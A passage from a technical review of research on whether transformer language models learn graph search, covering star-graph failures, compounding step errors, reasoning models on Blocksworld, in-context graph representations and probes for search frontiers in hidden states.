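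Models can carry out a longer search than they can learn directly. The best models trained on depth 5 still beat guessing at depth 8, but models trained on depth 6, 7 or 8 from the outset did no better than chance. When the training answers spelled out the route backwards from the target, models solved graphs of depth 20 after only 20 training updates. Models mostly struggle to discover the search method from final answers, though there is also a limit to how long a search they can carry out.

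When Qwen2.5-7B faced graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95 percent of its errors named a node further along the correct arm. A model would make this mistake if it traced back from the target and stopped too soon. Scoring the answers only as right or wrong would make these errors look like failures to find the arm.

### Training signal or architecture?

Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed the training method, and their results with reversed paths are good evidence that the architecture could express a solution. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, showed that the choice of training problems also matters. They trained a six-layer transformer on 883 million generated problems with graphs of up to 41 nodes. Most problems drawn from ordinary random graphs needed a lookahead of only one or two steps, and a model trained on them did badly on deeper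 ones. The model became nearly perfect when every lookahead was equally common in training and the graphs offered no useful shortcuts.

Differences in training data and architecture may explain why this result seems to contradict the depth ceiling. Saparov and colleagues mixed shallow and deep problems, so a model could learn a short search first and then extend it, whereas *The Depth Ceiling* trained each model on a single depth. In the main experiments of Saparov and colleagues, every token could also draw on the whole prompt. In a standard language model, a token can draw only on earlier text, so if 7→1 appears in the prompt before 1→8, the hidden states for 7→1 contain no information about the edge that connects it to the goal.

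This restriction explains part of the difficulty. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) found that standard left-to-right models trained on star graphs could learn the task if each arm's edges appeared in order, even with edges from other arms in between. The models failed when the edges were fully shuffled, even on a nine-node graph.

But it does not make the task impossible. Frydenlund also got models to learn from fully shuffled edges by hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer tokens during training. Without the previous node in its input, a model has to work out several edges at once, which gives it practice at part of the full search. Training the model to rank all the nodes still to come, instead of predicting only the next one, also worked. In his view, models fail the original task because it can't be learned in pieces, and the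 Clever Hans cheat is only one cause of that. *The Depth Ceiling* fits this account. Its models are never trained on the later nodes as targets, so they can't learn the cheat, but they still hit a limit.

None of these remedies works well on large graphs. Frydenlund's methods worked less well as he added arms or lengthened them. Saparov and colleagues found that fewer training runs succeeded as graphs grew, and that wider models did not need less training. Letting models write out a depth-first search made the task easier but did not remove the problem. The evidence shows that next-token prediction can sometimes produce search, but it doesn't explain why learning becomes so much harder as graphs grow. Experiments on models this small also can't establish a limit for frontier models.

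### From single moves to complete routes

A model that usually picks the right move can still fail on a long route. If each move is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* correct moves is *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.95, that chance is about 0.60 for 10 moves, 0.36 for 20, and 0.08 for 50. Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this "snowballing" from the failure on star graphs, where the model takes the wrong arm at the first move and then follows it without error.

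In practice, errors at different moves are rarely independent. Take a star graph with two arms and ten moves from start to goal. A model that guesses the first move and looks up the other nine has an average step accuracy of (0.5 + 9)/10 = 0.95, but it completes only 50 percent of routes. A model that gets every move wrong on 5 percent of graphs and makes no errors on the rest also has a step accuracy of 0.95, but it completes 95 percent of routes. These models need very different remedies, and step accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

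Podstawski measured both quantities for six graph algorithms, using a separately fine-tuned copy of each model for each algorithm. The algorithms were breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm, graph colouring, which gives neighbouring nodes different colours, and the Borůvka and Prim algorithms, which find the cheapest set of edges that connects every node. He tested the models on 150 graphs of 20 to 30 nodes. The table gives his results in percent, next to the rollout accuracy expected if errors were independent, given an average of about 25 moves.

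| Algorithm | Llama-3.2-1B: steps | Rollouts | If independent | Qwen2.5-1.5B: steps | Rollouts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.90 | 97.33 | 97 | 96.99 | 95.33 | 46 |
| Depth-first search | 99.84 | 96.00 | 96 | 96.96 | 94.00 | 46 |
| Colouring | 98.77 | 80.00 | 73 | 99.24 | 86.00 | 82 |
| Borůvka | 92.70 | 21.33 | 16 | 92.92 | 25.33 | 17 |
| Prim | 93.90 | 41.33 | 21 | 87.74 | 14.67 | 4 |
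| Dijkstra | 83.54 | 13.33 | 1 | 86.68 | 17.33 | 3 |

In nearly every row, the models complete at least as many runs as they would if their errors were independent, which means that the errors cluster in some graphs. The clearest case is Qwen on breadth-first search, which completes 95 percent of runs, compared with the 46 percent expected from independent errors. Llama's drop from 93 to 21 percent on Borůvka does not show that its mistakes lead to further mistakes, because independent errors would have produced a larger drop, to about 16 percent.

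Podstawski's set-up gives a further reason not to blame the gap on states that the models created themselves. Until its first mistake, a model passes through exactly the states on which Podstawski measured step accuracy. Because the models always choose their most probable action, that mistake must also count as a step error. States the model created itself matter only after that, when they affect whether the run can still end in the right answer.

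In failed runs of Dijkstra's algorithm, the first mistake came at about the fourth move on average, compared with about move 20 in failed Borůvka runs, where the final answers were mostly right. When an outside program corrected every mistake in Dijkstra's algorithm, Llama still needed 4.2 corrections per graph and Qwen needed 3.4. Checking each move would therefore find mistakes early in Dijkstra runs, but few until late in a typical Borůvka run.

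These accuracies depend on fine-tuning. Before that, neither model completed any run in 1,800 attempts across the six algorithms, and asking for a short rationale before each action did not help.

### Reasoning models

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* shows how much written reasoning helped the models of 2025. On the hard problems in NLGraph, an existing set of graph questions, DeepSeek's R1 gave a correct full path 96 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99 percent, and GPT-4o scored 75 percent.

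Those problems are easier than they look because their graphs have many edges as well as many nodes, and the average lookahead is at most about 1.8. On new problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800, accuracy dropped abruptly once the search became deep enough. It also dropped on long chains, where each node has only one continuation and the model never has to choose. Some of the failures on long routes therefore occur because the model loses track of a long sequence.

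By April 2026, a stronger model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had gone much further. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a planner rearranges towers of blocks one block at a time. The puzzle resembles a star graph, with the table at the centre and each tower as an arm. The prompt lists, in scrambled order, which block stands on which. To free a block, the model has to trace everything above it.

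| Problem set | Valid plans | Valid plans of optimal length |
|---|---|---|
| Ever taller towers, one target block | 13 of 48 | 13 |
| Ever more towers, one target in each | 14 of 43 | 9 |
| Height, towers and targets all growing | 16 of 33 | 16 |
| Ever more towers, two targets in each | 18 of 50 | 5 |

These counts come from the paper's detailed results. They do not match its main text, which gives a success rate of about 58 percent for the second and fourth sets.

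The totals are low partly because the problems become so extreme, with towers of almost 1,000 blocks. In the set where everything grows, Gemini solved the 15 easiest problems using the shortest possible plans, which ran to as many as 422 steps, but it solved only one of the remaining 18. The wording of the puzzle mattered little overall. When Bohnet and colleagues restated the problems as abstract operations on a graph, the model solved 14 of 48 in the first set and 14 of 33 in the third, again always with the shortest plan.

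"Near-optimal" therefore describes only the valid plans, and only for some kinds of problem. With two targets in each tower, most valid plans were about 25 to 35 percent longer than necessary. Problems with one target per tower are much easier than route-finding on an arbitrary graph because they split into separate tasks that the model can finish one after another. The model is also given every connection explicitly in these problems, whereas inferring a graph from a random walk is a separate difficulty, even for frontier models.

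Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of an optimal plan, however long the plan was. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model works through the problem step by step in text. The evidence is indirect because they could see only token counts and summaries of the reasoning, but the contrast with GPT-5.4's seven steps without reasoning also supports their interpretation.

Many of Gemini's failed plans had exactly the optimal number of steps. The model may have found the right plan but named a wrong block somewhere in it. Even rare errors of this kind can ruin long plans. If errors are independent, a model would need to get 99.86 percent of steps right to complete half of all 500-step plans.

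## Can a model use a graph that it has learned from its context?

In graph tracing, a model has to infer a graph from a walk on it. Open-weight models infer the graph well enough to continue the walk, and their hidden states come to reflect it. They mostly fail to answer other questions about the same graph, although worked examples on other graphs help.

### How a walk reshapes the hidden states

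Park and colleagues tested square grids, rings and hexagonal lattices. For the rings, they replaced the walk with random pairs of neighbours. With little context, the hidden states reflected the words' ordinary meanings. As the context grew, plots of their first two principal components came to resemble the graph, most clearly in the deeper layers of Llama-3.1-8B. "Apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides of one ring. Their vectors were close together at layer 6, as expected for two fruits, but far apart by layer 26. Four other models with one to nine billion parameters gave similar results.

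Park and colleagues scored the model's continuations by adding up the probability it gave to all valid neighbours of the current word. If the graph is the chain apple–car–bird–water and the current word is "car", the score is the probability of "apple" plus that of "bird". This score began to climb steeply only after the Dirichlet energy was close to its minimum. So over some range of context lengths, the hidden states already reflected the graph while the continuations were still poor.

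A model could also score well without any map, by finding an earlier mention of the current word and copying the word next to it. Park and colleagues compared Llama with a baseline that scores 1 if the current node has already appeared in the context and 0 otherwise. If each of *n* nodes is equally likely at each of *l* positions, the expected score is

$$p=1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

With 25 nodes, the baseline that requires one earlier appearance reaches 0.87 after 50 words and 0.98 after 100. A second baseline, which requires two, reaches 0.60 and 0.91. Llama's accuracy followed neither curve. It rose slowly at first, then much faster after a turning point that came later for larger grids. This rules out perfect copying after one or two appearances, but not copying that becomes reliable gradually, which would also match neither curve. On hexagonal lattices, Llama generally scored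 below both baselines. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which runs the grid task on models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters, likewise treats the point at which copying becomes possible as a reference mark, not an upper bound.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, devised a better test of copying. They gave each node of a 4-by-4 grid four words from one category, such as animals or food. At every step of the walk, Gemma-2-27B saw one of the current node's four words, chosen at random. The researchers kept certain word-to-word transitions out of the context, then tested the model on those transitions. After a long walk, the model favoured the valid words over invalid ones, so it was doing more than repeating word pairs it had seen. It could still have learned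 a rule such as "food words follow animal words" without representing the layout of the grid.

Park and colleagues offer a theory of why the plots look like the graph. If a set of vectors minimises Dirichlet energy without collapsing to a point or a line, its first two principal components match the graph's *spectral embedding*, the coordinates that mathematicians use to draw a graph from its edges. In Llama, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.95 for the grid and 0.94 for the ring, but only 0.75 for the hexagonal lattice. They also suggest that the model runs something like an energy minimisation as it processes the context. That is much harder to establish, because any process that moves neighbours' vectors closer together would lower the energy, including simple local averaging.

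They also ran a small causal test in which they rescaled the first two principal components of the hidden state of the walk's last word to match the average for another node, as if the walk had ended there. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new node in 61 percent of ring cases and 57 percent of grid cases, compared with 20 and 17 percent without the edit. Rescaling three components raised the figures to 77 and 68 percent. A random edit had almost no effect.

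So these components influence Llama's answer when it continues a walk. Park and colleagues call the test rudimentary and the causal relationship incomplete. The edit also changes only the walk's apparent position, not any of the edges. Llama could have responded by looking up the new node's neighbours in the text, without using the rest of the encoded grid.

### Moving the walk into the user's message

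Lepori and colleagues asked whether a model can use such a graph outside the walk. They tested four open-weight models: Gemma-3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo-2 with 13 billion. The graphs were grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

As in the earlier finding, Dirichlet energy generally fell and distance correlation generally rose as the context grew. There were exceptions, such as OLMo's representation of the 16-word line, which formed early and later collapsed. Lepori and colleagues therefore used the context length with the highest distance correlation for each combination of model, graph and prompt format. For the grids, these lengths ranged from 100 to 1,550 tokens.

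They then compared two ways of presenting the same task. In the *prefilled* condition, the walk was at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from the last word. In the *instruction* condition, the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, so several formatting tokens separated the walk from the prediction. They counted an answer as correct if it was any valid neighbour of the walk's last word.

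Across 1,000 random assignments of words to nodes, the models reliably gave a valid word in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition. The quality of the representations did not explain the difference, since energy and distance correlation were about equal in the two conditions, and the small difference favoured the instruction condition. Longer contexts of 1,500 tokens did not help either.

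This is a dissociation as defined in the introduction, and it is well controlled because the graph and the measured representations are nearly the same in the successful and unsuccessful cases. It is less clear what the delay disrupts. In the prefilled condition, the model makes its prediction at the current node's own token, so it can search directly for earlier mentions of that word. In the instruction condition, it makes the prediction at a formatting token, so it has to retrieve the last word of the walk before it can find a neighbour. A model could fail at this retrieval even if it could use the graph. Repeating the last word immediately before the answer would be one way to test this. If accuracy recovered, the problem would lie in finding the current node.

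### Adaptive world modeling

The second task of Lepori and colleagues, which they call *adaptive world modeling*, puts the query word close to the answer. The prompt contains a walk followed by a few examples of a rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new word. Take this grid, which the model never sees:

```
lamp    river   coin    bread
chair   tiger   glass   road
stone   piano   leaf    cloud
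shoe    fence   milk    clock
```

The walk might begin "lamp, chair, tiger, piano, leaf, glass". The prompt then gives examples such as lamp → stone and coin → leaf, followed by the query "road". In each example, the second word is two rows below the first, so the answer is "clock". Words two rows apart never appear next to each other in the walk.

They also tested a one-step rule and, on the 5-by-5 grid, a rule that moves two rows down and one column across. The prompts contained ten examples, or six for the two-step rule on the 4-by-4 grid, where only eight pairs exist. Most tests used the prefilled format, in which the same models had successfully continued walks. Gemma-3-27B did about as badly when the whole task was in the user's message.

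All four models struggled. Their best results were about 40 percent, for the one-step and two-step rules on the 4-by-4 grid. For the one-step rule, that is close to what a model would score by picking a neighbour of the query word at random, a strategy that needs no understanding of the rule. Lepori and colleagues calculate this baseline as follows:

| Graph | Expected accuracy of a random neighbour under the one-step rule |
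|---|---|
| Line of 16 words | 53.3% |
| Line of 25 words | 52.1% |
| 4-by-4 grid | 33.3% |
| 5-by-5 grid | 31.2% |

The baseline is higher for lines because a word has at most two neighbours there.

They give no such baseline for the two-step rule, since its answers are never neighbours of the query word. On the 4-by-4 grid, the eight two-step pairs use each of the 16 words exactly once, so six examples and the query account for 13 words. A model that picked any of the three remaining words would be right a third of the time without knowing any edges. If the examples leave out only tiger → fence and road → clock, for instance, the candidates for "road" are "tiger", "fence" and "clock". The models' 40 percent is therefore weak evidence that they used the grid, though the results don't show that they used elimination instead.

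The two-step rule also requires the model to use direction, not only to know which words are neighbours. The words "clock", "leaf", "tiger" and "coin" are all exactly two edges from "road", so a model that knew every distance in the grid but no directions would have to guess among them. Over all eight possible queries, it would be right 25 percent of the time. To do better, the model has to recognise that all the examples move the same way and continue in that direction from a new starting point. Dirichlet energy and distance correlation measure adjacency and distance, so a good score on either does not show that the model can use the direction "down".

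### Is the rule or the map at fault?

Difficulty learning the rule from examples can't explain all of the models' failure on this task. Lepori and colleagues tested this by replacing the walk with an explicit map that gave every word's coordinates. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75 percent on the 4-by-4 grid for the one-step and two-step rules, though results varied between models and graphs.

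However, the explicit map makes the task easier in two ways. The model does not have to infer the graph, and it is also given directions, so "two rows down" becomes a simple change to a coordinate. The improvement shows that these models can learn a rule about labelled positions, but not that they could apply the rule from a perfect list of edges. Replacing the walk with such a list would test that separately.

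Lepori and colleagues also looked at the hidden states of words in the rule examples. These reflected the grid less well than the hidden states of the same words in the walk. In the illustration, the model's vectors for "lamp" and "chair" might be relatively close together while it reads the walk but not when it reaches the examples. Lepori and colleagues take the weaker match to the grid as a sign that the model does not use the graph when working with the rule.

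That reading is plausible, but the comparison is not quite even. On the 4-by-4 grid, each word appears at most once in the two-step examples, whereas most words appear several times in the window taken from the walk. Averages over fewer mentions are noisier, and noise tends to raise normalised energy when the vectors do reflect the graph. Also, a word in the walk follows one of its neighbours, while a word in the examples follows a formatting word or a word two steps away. Any trace of the preceding word in a word's vector would therefore make the grid harder to detect in the examples.

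Two further checks tested simpler explanations for the poor accuracy. Gemma-3-27B did no better with a longer walk. The other check showed the models the task several times in one prompt, which contained three 500-step walks over the same 5-by-5 grid, each followed by three examples of the same rule, and ended with the query. Accuracy remained poor, which suggested that the models had not merely failed to notice that the examples and the walk were connected.

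### Frontier reasoning models

Lepori and colleagues gave the same task to four reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model received a walk of 1,500 tokens or, for the lines, 1,500 pairs of neighbours. The Gemini models could write up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning, while the GPT-5 models set their own limit.

Many of these models did much better than the open-weight ones on lines and had some success there with both the one-step and two-step rules, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Reconstructing a line in text is fairly simple, since each word has at most two neighbours and the pairs link up into one chain. A grid has more edges, and the model must fit them together in two dimensions.

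Both Gemini models reached ceiling accuracy when given the explicit coordinates, so the rule itself was not the obstacle. They were less reliable when Lepori and colleagues showed them a walk and asked them to describe the structure behind it. In a separate call, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each description and marked it correct if it mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put every word in the wrong place. Both models scored well but not perfectly on this lenient test, so their rate of fully correct maps can't have been higher.

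When the prompt stated the size of the grid and explained that the examples map one position to another, accuracy improved but was still imperfect. This is further evidence that much of the difficulty is in working out the map from the walk.

The delay that hurt the open-weight models was much less of a problem for the frontier models. All of them except Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the next word well, especially on grids. They could therefore name a neighbour in a grid, but they failed to apply a rule to it.

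Written reasoning did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did worse with only 128 tokens of reasoning, the minimum Lepori and colleagues could set. But Flash sometimes did much better with none, particularly when it predicted the next word on lines. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then has to rely on its hidden states, which may encode the graph better than its written reasoning does.

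They could not test this because they had no access to the frontier models' hidden states. The grid failures of GPT-5 and Gemini therefore do not show a dissociation, since these models, unlike the open-weight ones, may never have formed an adequate representation of the grid. All four models date from 2025, so their scores do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

### Worked examples from other graphs

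*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) revisited the two-step task with newer open-weight models. The main experiments used the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and others used models from the Llama-3, Gemma-4 and Ministral-3 families. The graphs were three rectangular grids, a grid with triangular cells, and a grid whose edges wrap round to the opposite side.

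The prompts contained up to 32 complete demonstrations before the query. Each demonstration had its own walk, rule examples and answer, and a new assignment of fruit names to nodes. The demonstrations therefore showed the model how a walk and a rule fit together, but not where any fruit was in the query's grid.

In Matsutani and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and then levelled off for all three Qwen3 models on all five graphs. It rose even when the demonstrations used graphs of a different shape from the query's. This qualifies the negative result that Lepori and colleagues obtained with repeated tasks. Their prompts repeated one grid at most three times, with the same words in the same places. Matsutani and colleagues argue that such repetition might let a model copy answers or rule them out. The demonstrations in Matsutani and colleagues' main experiments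 keep the shape of the query's graph but reassign the words to its nodes each time.

The demonstrations did not improve the model's representation of the query's graph. Matsutani and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict which nodes were adjacent, and scored it by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a true edge above a pair of unconnected nodes. The score stayed about the same from 0 to 32 demonstrations, as did the normalised Dirichlet energy. The model therefore used the graph better without encoding it better, which supports the original claim that how well a model uses a graph can differ from how well it encodes it.

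The demonstrations did change where the hidden states encoded the graph. Probes trained on prompts with demonstrations could not read the graph from prompts without them. Matsutani and colleagues propose that the demonstrations move the graph into a part of the hidden state from which later computation can read it more easily. They also report that the hidden states shifted at nearly a right angle to the directions that encoded the graph. That angle is weak evidence on its own, because even a random direction in the smallest model's 2,560-dimensional hidden state lies about 88 degrees from any given plane. The probes' failure to transfer is better evidence, but it shows only that the relocation accompanies the higher accuracy, not that it causes it.

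To test whether the models used the graph, Matsutani and colleagues erased the probe's directions from the activations for the words in the query's walk at every layer. They retrained the probe and repeated the erasure 20 times, because a single pass could leave other traces of the graph. As a control, they made changes of equal size in random directions. Erasing the graph lowered the probability of the correct answer more than the control did, and the difference was larger with demonstrations than without. They conclude that demonstrations make the models use the graph more, but still only partially. The erased directions may also have carried other information relevant to the task, which the control does not rule out.

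Some of the improvement may come from elimination rather than from using the graph. On the 4-by-4 grid, the prompts again contain six rule examples, so elimination is as effective as before, and demonstrations are a good way to teach it. In one published prompt, the query is "pear", which appears only once in the walk, between two mentions of "lemon". The correct answer is "cucumber", but no two moves in the walk lead there from "pear", so a model would have to complete the grid from its other connections. Alternatively, it could narrow the answer to "plum" and "cucumber", the only fruits in the walk that are missing from the examples and the query, and be right half the time by choosing between them at random. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that elimination contributes to the gains.

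A graph that the prompt states seems easier to use than one the model has to infer. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models a scrambled order of the weekdays as a rule instead of as a walk through that order. In Gemma-4-31B, distances among the hidden states at the end of the prompt then had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the new order and about zero with the normal one. When David and Fomin replaced the hidden state for one day with that for another, the model gave the second day's successor in the scrambled order. The effect was clear in the largest Gemma and Qwen models but weakened or reversed in smaller ones.

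By contrast, Park and colleagues found that the normal weekly cycle still dominated Llama's hidden states after many scrambled pairs. The studies used different models, specified the order differently and measured different tokens, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of an explicit rule. The difference in results is consistent with the improvement that Lepori and colleagues saw with an explicit map.

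### How strong is the case that the graph is inert?

Calling a representation "inert" is a causal claim, but most of Lepori and colleagues' evidence for it is correlational. They measured representations and accuracy, varied the prompt, and found that good representations often went with wrong answers. They did not show that editing the graph in the hidden states leaves the answers unchanged. Their experiments show that a decodable graph is not enough for success on these prompts, but not whether the graph had no effect on the answers or an effect too weak to produce the right one.

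The later results favour a weaker reading of "largely inert". Llama's answers changed when Park and colleagues moved its apparent position in the graph, and the Qwen3 models used the encoded graph more when the prompt included demonstrations. Whether a model uses the graph therefore depends on the prompt, which the definition of inertness allows. The poor scores without demonstrations do not show a fixed limit on what the models can do with a graph they have encoded.

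Hosseini and colleagues found some indirect evidence that continuing a walk and answering a question involve different computations. During walks, the path traced by successive hidden states became straighter as the context grew and predictions improved. In question-and-answer prompts, the path did not become consistently straighter over the answers, even when the answers were correct. None of the question-and-answer tasks involved a graph, and the study included no causal edits, so the result is at most a hint about why the delay matters.

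Neither task in Lepori and colleagues requires the model to search for a path. Predicting the next word takes a single step with no goal. The two-step rule has a fixed direction and length, so the model never has to choose between branches, keep a search frontier or back up from a dead end. Like route-finding, the rule does require the model to combine edges that the walk does not show together. A model that could not combine them would have more difficulty with longer routes, but success on this task would not show that a model can search.

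Even a route-finding version of the task would require little search on these grids. There are 20 shortest paths from "lamp" to "clock", and every move down or to the right lies on one of them. A model that could tell which neighbour was nearer to the goal could therefore follow a shortest path without looking ahead. To test whether a model searches a graph it has learned from a walk, researchers would need graphs with dead ends and misleading branches, such as the star graphs on which models fail when they have to name the first move immediately.

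## Does the model represent the search itself, or only the map?

A model may fail to search a graph that it encodes because it keeps no record of the search. A graph's edges stay the same whatever the question, but a search has a state, including its frontier, that changes at every step. In the six-node graph from the introduction, the edge C–E is present whichever route the question asks for. The frontier {B, C} occurs only in a search that starts at A, and one step later it becomes {D, E}. On this explanation, the hidden states encode the six edges but not the frontier.

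If that is right, probes on a model that fails at route-finding should detect edges but not search state. The prediction about search state is much harder to test, because researchers have to guess which search the model might run and where it would keep the state. The state could change from layer to layer in a model that answers immediately, or from one position to the next in a model that takes extra steps before it answers.

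If the prompt lists the edges before the question, the hidden states of the edge list can't depend on the start or the goal, because each token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. Those states can hold facts about the graph as a whole, but a search frontier for this particular question can appear only in the hidden states of the question's tokens or later ones.

### Llama-3.1 on a two-step tree

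Eberle and colleagues looked for the steps of a search inside Llama-3.1-8B. Their approach, AlgEval, starts with candidate algorithms and checks whether a model's attention and hidden states match them. The prompt described a tree of rooms, two steps deep, and asked whether a path led from the lobby to a goal room. Llama had to answer "yes" or "no" in a single token, so any search had to take place within its 32 layers. The candidates were breadth-first search, depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm, and each layer might carry out one step.

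Eberle and colleagues extracted a sequence of steps by taking the two rooms whose hidden states were most similar at each layer. They compared this sequence with every order in which breadth-first or depth-first search could explore the tree. Matching steps had to come in the right order, but they didn't have to be in adjacent layers. Even with this lenient rule, the average share of matching steps was only 0.18 for breadth-first search and 0.24 for depth-first search. Llama-3.1-70B also didn't match either algorithm closely.

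The attention patterns suggested a more gradual process. At the final token, where the model produces its answer, attention favoured rooms on the correct path in 14 of the 32 layers and rooms on the incorrect path in three. Early and middle layers attended to pairs of linked rooms. Attention to the goal peaked in layers 13 and 14, then attention shifted to the correct response around layer 19. Across the layers, the goal's hidden states also moved away from those of its closest competitor, a room on the same branch. Eberle and colleagues interpret these results as a drift towards the right answer rather than an exhaustive search.

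*How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?*, the shorter conference version of the study, concludes that the results don't support the idea that Llama forms or uses an accurate map of the environment. Llama in this study is therefore a poor example of a model that has the map but cannot search it, because by this account it may lack both the map and the ability to search.

The evidence that the model lacks either a map or a search is limited. Eberle and colleagues inferred the lack of a map mostly from attention and did not train a probe for edges. Two rooms may have similar vectors because of their names or their positions in the prompt, in which case the most similar pair is weak evidence about a search. They give no chance level for the shares of 0.18 and 0.24. They also found that neighbouring layers had very similar geometry (above 0.95 from layer 4 onwards), with no abrupt changes that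 might mark the steps of an algorithm, but neighbouring layers would tend to look alike under almost any algorithm because each layer adds an update to the vectors it receives. The attention analysis traces how the model reached a correct response on a tiny tree, so it can't show what goes wrong on a harder one.

### Searches that a frontier probe would miss

A transformer can extend a search by more than one edge per layer. Saparov and colleagues proposed that the small transformers they trained on graph search do this by storing, in the vector for each node, the set of nodes reachable from it within some number of steps. In this proposal, each layer copies the set stored for a node at the boundary of that set and merges the two.

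In the chain 5→7→1→8→3, node 5 holds {5, 7} and node 1 holds {1, 8} after one layer. After two layers, node 5 holds {5, 7, 1} and node 1 holds {1, 8, 3}. In the third layer, node 5 copies from node 1 and then holds the whole chain. Its reach has grown from one edge to two to four. At that rate, six layers could cover 32 edges, whereas a frontier that advanced by one edge per layer would cover six.

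*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) contains a proof that transformers have this kind of capacity. For any number of layers *k* from three upwards, it constructs a transformer that looks ahead

$$L=1+2^{k-3}$$

steps. Eight layers are enough for 33 steps and ten for 129. The construction needs vectors whose width grows with the number of nodes, and it lets every token read the whole prompt, which standard language models do not allow. It also sets the weights by hand, so the result concerns what a transformer can compute and leaves open whether ordinary training would find it. Still, a shortage of layers alone is an unlikely reason for a large model to fail after a handful of steps.

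These reachable sets depend only on the graph, as a map does, but computing them is most of the work of a search, so they don't clearly belong to either category. A test for one visited room or pair per layer, like the one on Llama, would probably find no order in them. A better probe for this method would test whether one node is reachable from another within two edges at one layer, within four at the next, and so on.

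### Frontiers in models that reason in hidden states

*Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, by Cheng and Zhang, contains a more direct test. They trained five versions of a small four-layer transformer to answer questions about directed graphs. Each prompt lists edges as statements such as "A is B", then names a start node and two candidates, only one of which is reachable from the start. All five versions learned from the same 400,000 problems, in which the correct candidate was three to six steps away. They then tested the models on problems with seven to twelve steps.

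Hidden states were compared with search frontiers using RSA, as described earlier. In the table, "latent" means the model feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, without turning it into a word.

| Version | What happens before the answer | Match with forward frontiers | Accuracy on 7–12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | Almost none | Below both latent versions |
| Pause-token | Six identical placeholder inputs | Almost none | Below both latent versions |
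| Chain-of-thought | A written proof | Some | Lowest |
| Full-latent | Six hidden states fed back in | Clear | Second highest |
| Bottleneck-latent | The same, but the answer can draw only on those six states | Clearest | Highest |

To measure whether deeper frontiers match later positions, Cheng and Zhang use a score they call *diagonality*. For each depth, they rank the positions by how well they match that frontier, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and then compute

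$$\text{diagonality}=\frac{S_{\text{fwd}}-S_{\text{static}}}{S_{\text{top}}-S_{\text{static}}}$$

$S_{\text{top}}$ is the sum of the best ranks at each depth. $S_{\text{static}}$ is the best total from a single fixed position, and $S_{\text{fwd}}$ is the best total from positions that never move backwards as depth increases. Suppose three positions have ranks (1, ½, 0) for the first frontier, (½, 1, 0) for the second and (0, ½, 1) for the third. The best fixed position is the middle one, with a total of 2. Moving forward through the positions gives 3, which is also the maximum, so diagonality is 1. If the first and third frontiers swap ranks, moving forward is no better than staying at the middle position, so diagonality is 0.

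The bottleneck version had the highest and most consistent diagonality from 3 to 12 steps, and the versions differed most clearly beyond the training range. Because diagonality uses only ranks, very weak correlations in the right order would also score 1, so it has to be read alongside the correlations themselves.

Cheng and Zhang found no comparable evidence of backward search. They started from both candidates at once, collected the nodes one edge back, then two edges back, and so on, and compared these sets with the hidden states. No version of this search consistently matched the hidden states. A model that traced back from one candidate at a time might not match the combined sets, so the result doesn't rule out every backward search.

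A better match with the frontiers did not always mean higher accuracy, as the chain-of-thought version shows. That version's match may come from the text it writes. Each step of the proof names a node on the correct path, which always belongs to the frontier at its depth. Just before the model writes that name, its hidden state will therefore resemble the frontier even if the model tracks no other branch.

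Good accuracy on short problems didn't require a frontier either. Cheng and Zhang redirected a few edges so that either the correct or the wrong candidate had more incoming edges, without changing the proof. This strongly affected the accuracy of the direct and pause-token versions, which had evidently learned to use edge counts as a cue. The chain-of-thought version was instead sensitive to the edge counts of the start node's neighbours. Either change affected the latent versions much less.

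Cheng and Zhang also found causal evidence in the bottleneck version. They built pairs of problems that differed only in where two edges at a chosen depth led, so that a different candidate was correct in each. They then ran one problem and replaced one of its six hidden states with the matching state from its partner. Replacing an early state could switch the answer when the altered edges were near the start, but only later states could do so when the edges were deeper. On eight-step problems with the change at depth 4, replacing a state raised the share of switched answers by up to about 70 percentage points. The pattern was less clear in the full-latent version and absent with pause tokens.

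A transformer can therefore hold a changing search state and use it to choose an answer. The state doesn't advance exactly one edge at a time, since six hidden states were enough for problems with up to 12 steps, and accuracy held up with five or seven. But this is a tiny model trained on a single task, and its design forces all its information about the graph through six vectors. Cheng and Zhang cite two studies from 2026 that found similar patterns in models without this feedback, where the patterns did not always affect the answer. In a pretrained model, a match with the search frontiers would need the same kind of transplant test before it counted as evidence of search.

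### Can a good enough map replace the search?

*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) describes path-finding that needs no frontier. Two-layer transformers learned to write shortest paths on graphs of three to ten nodes, with a best reported accuracy of 99.42 percent on graphs not seen in training. One-layer models could not learn the task.

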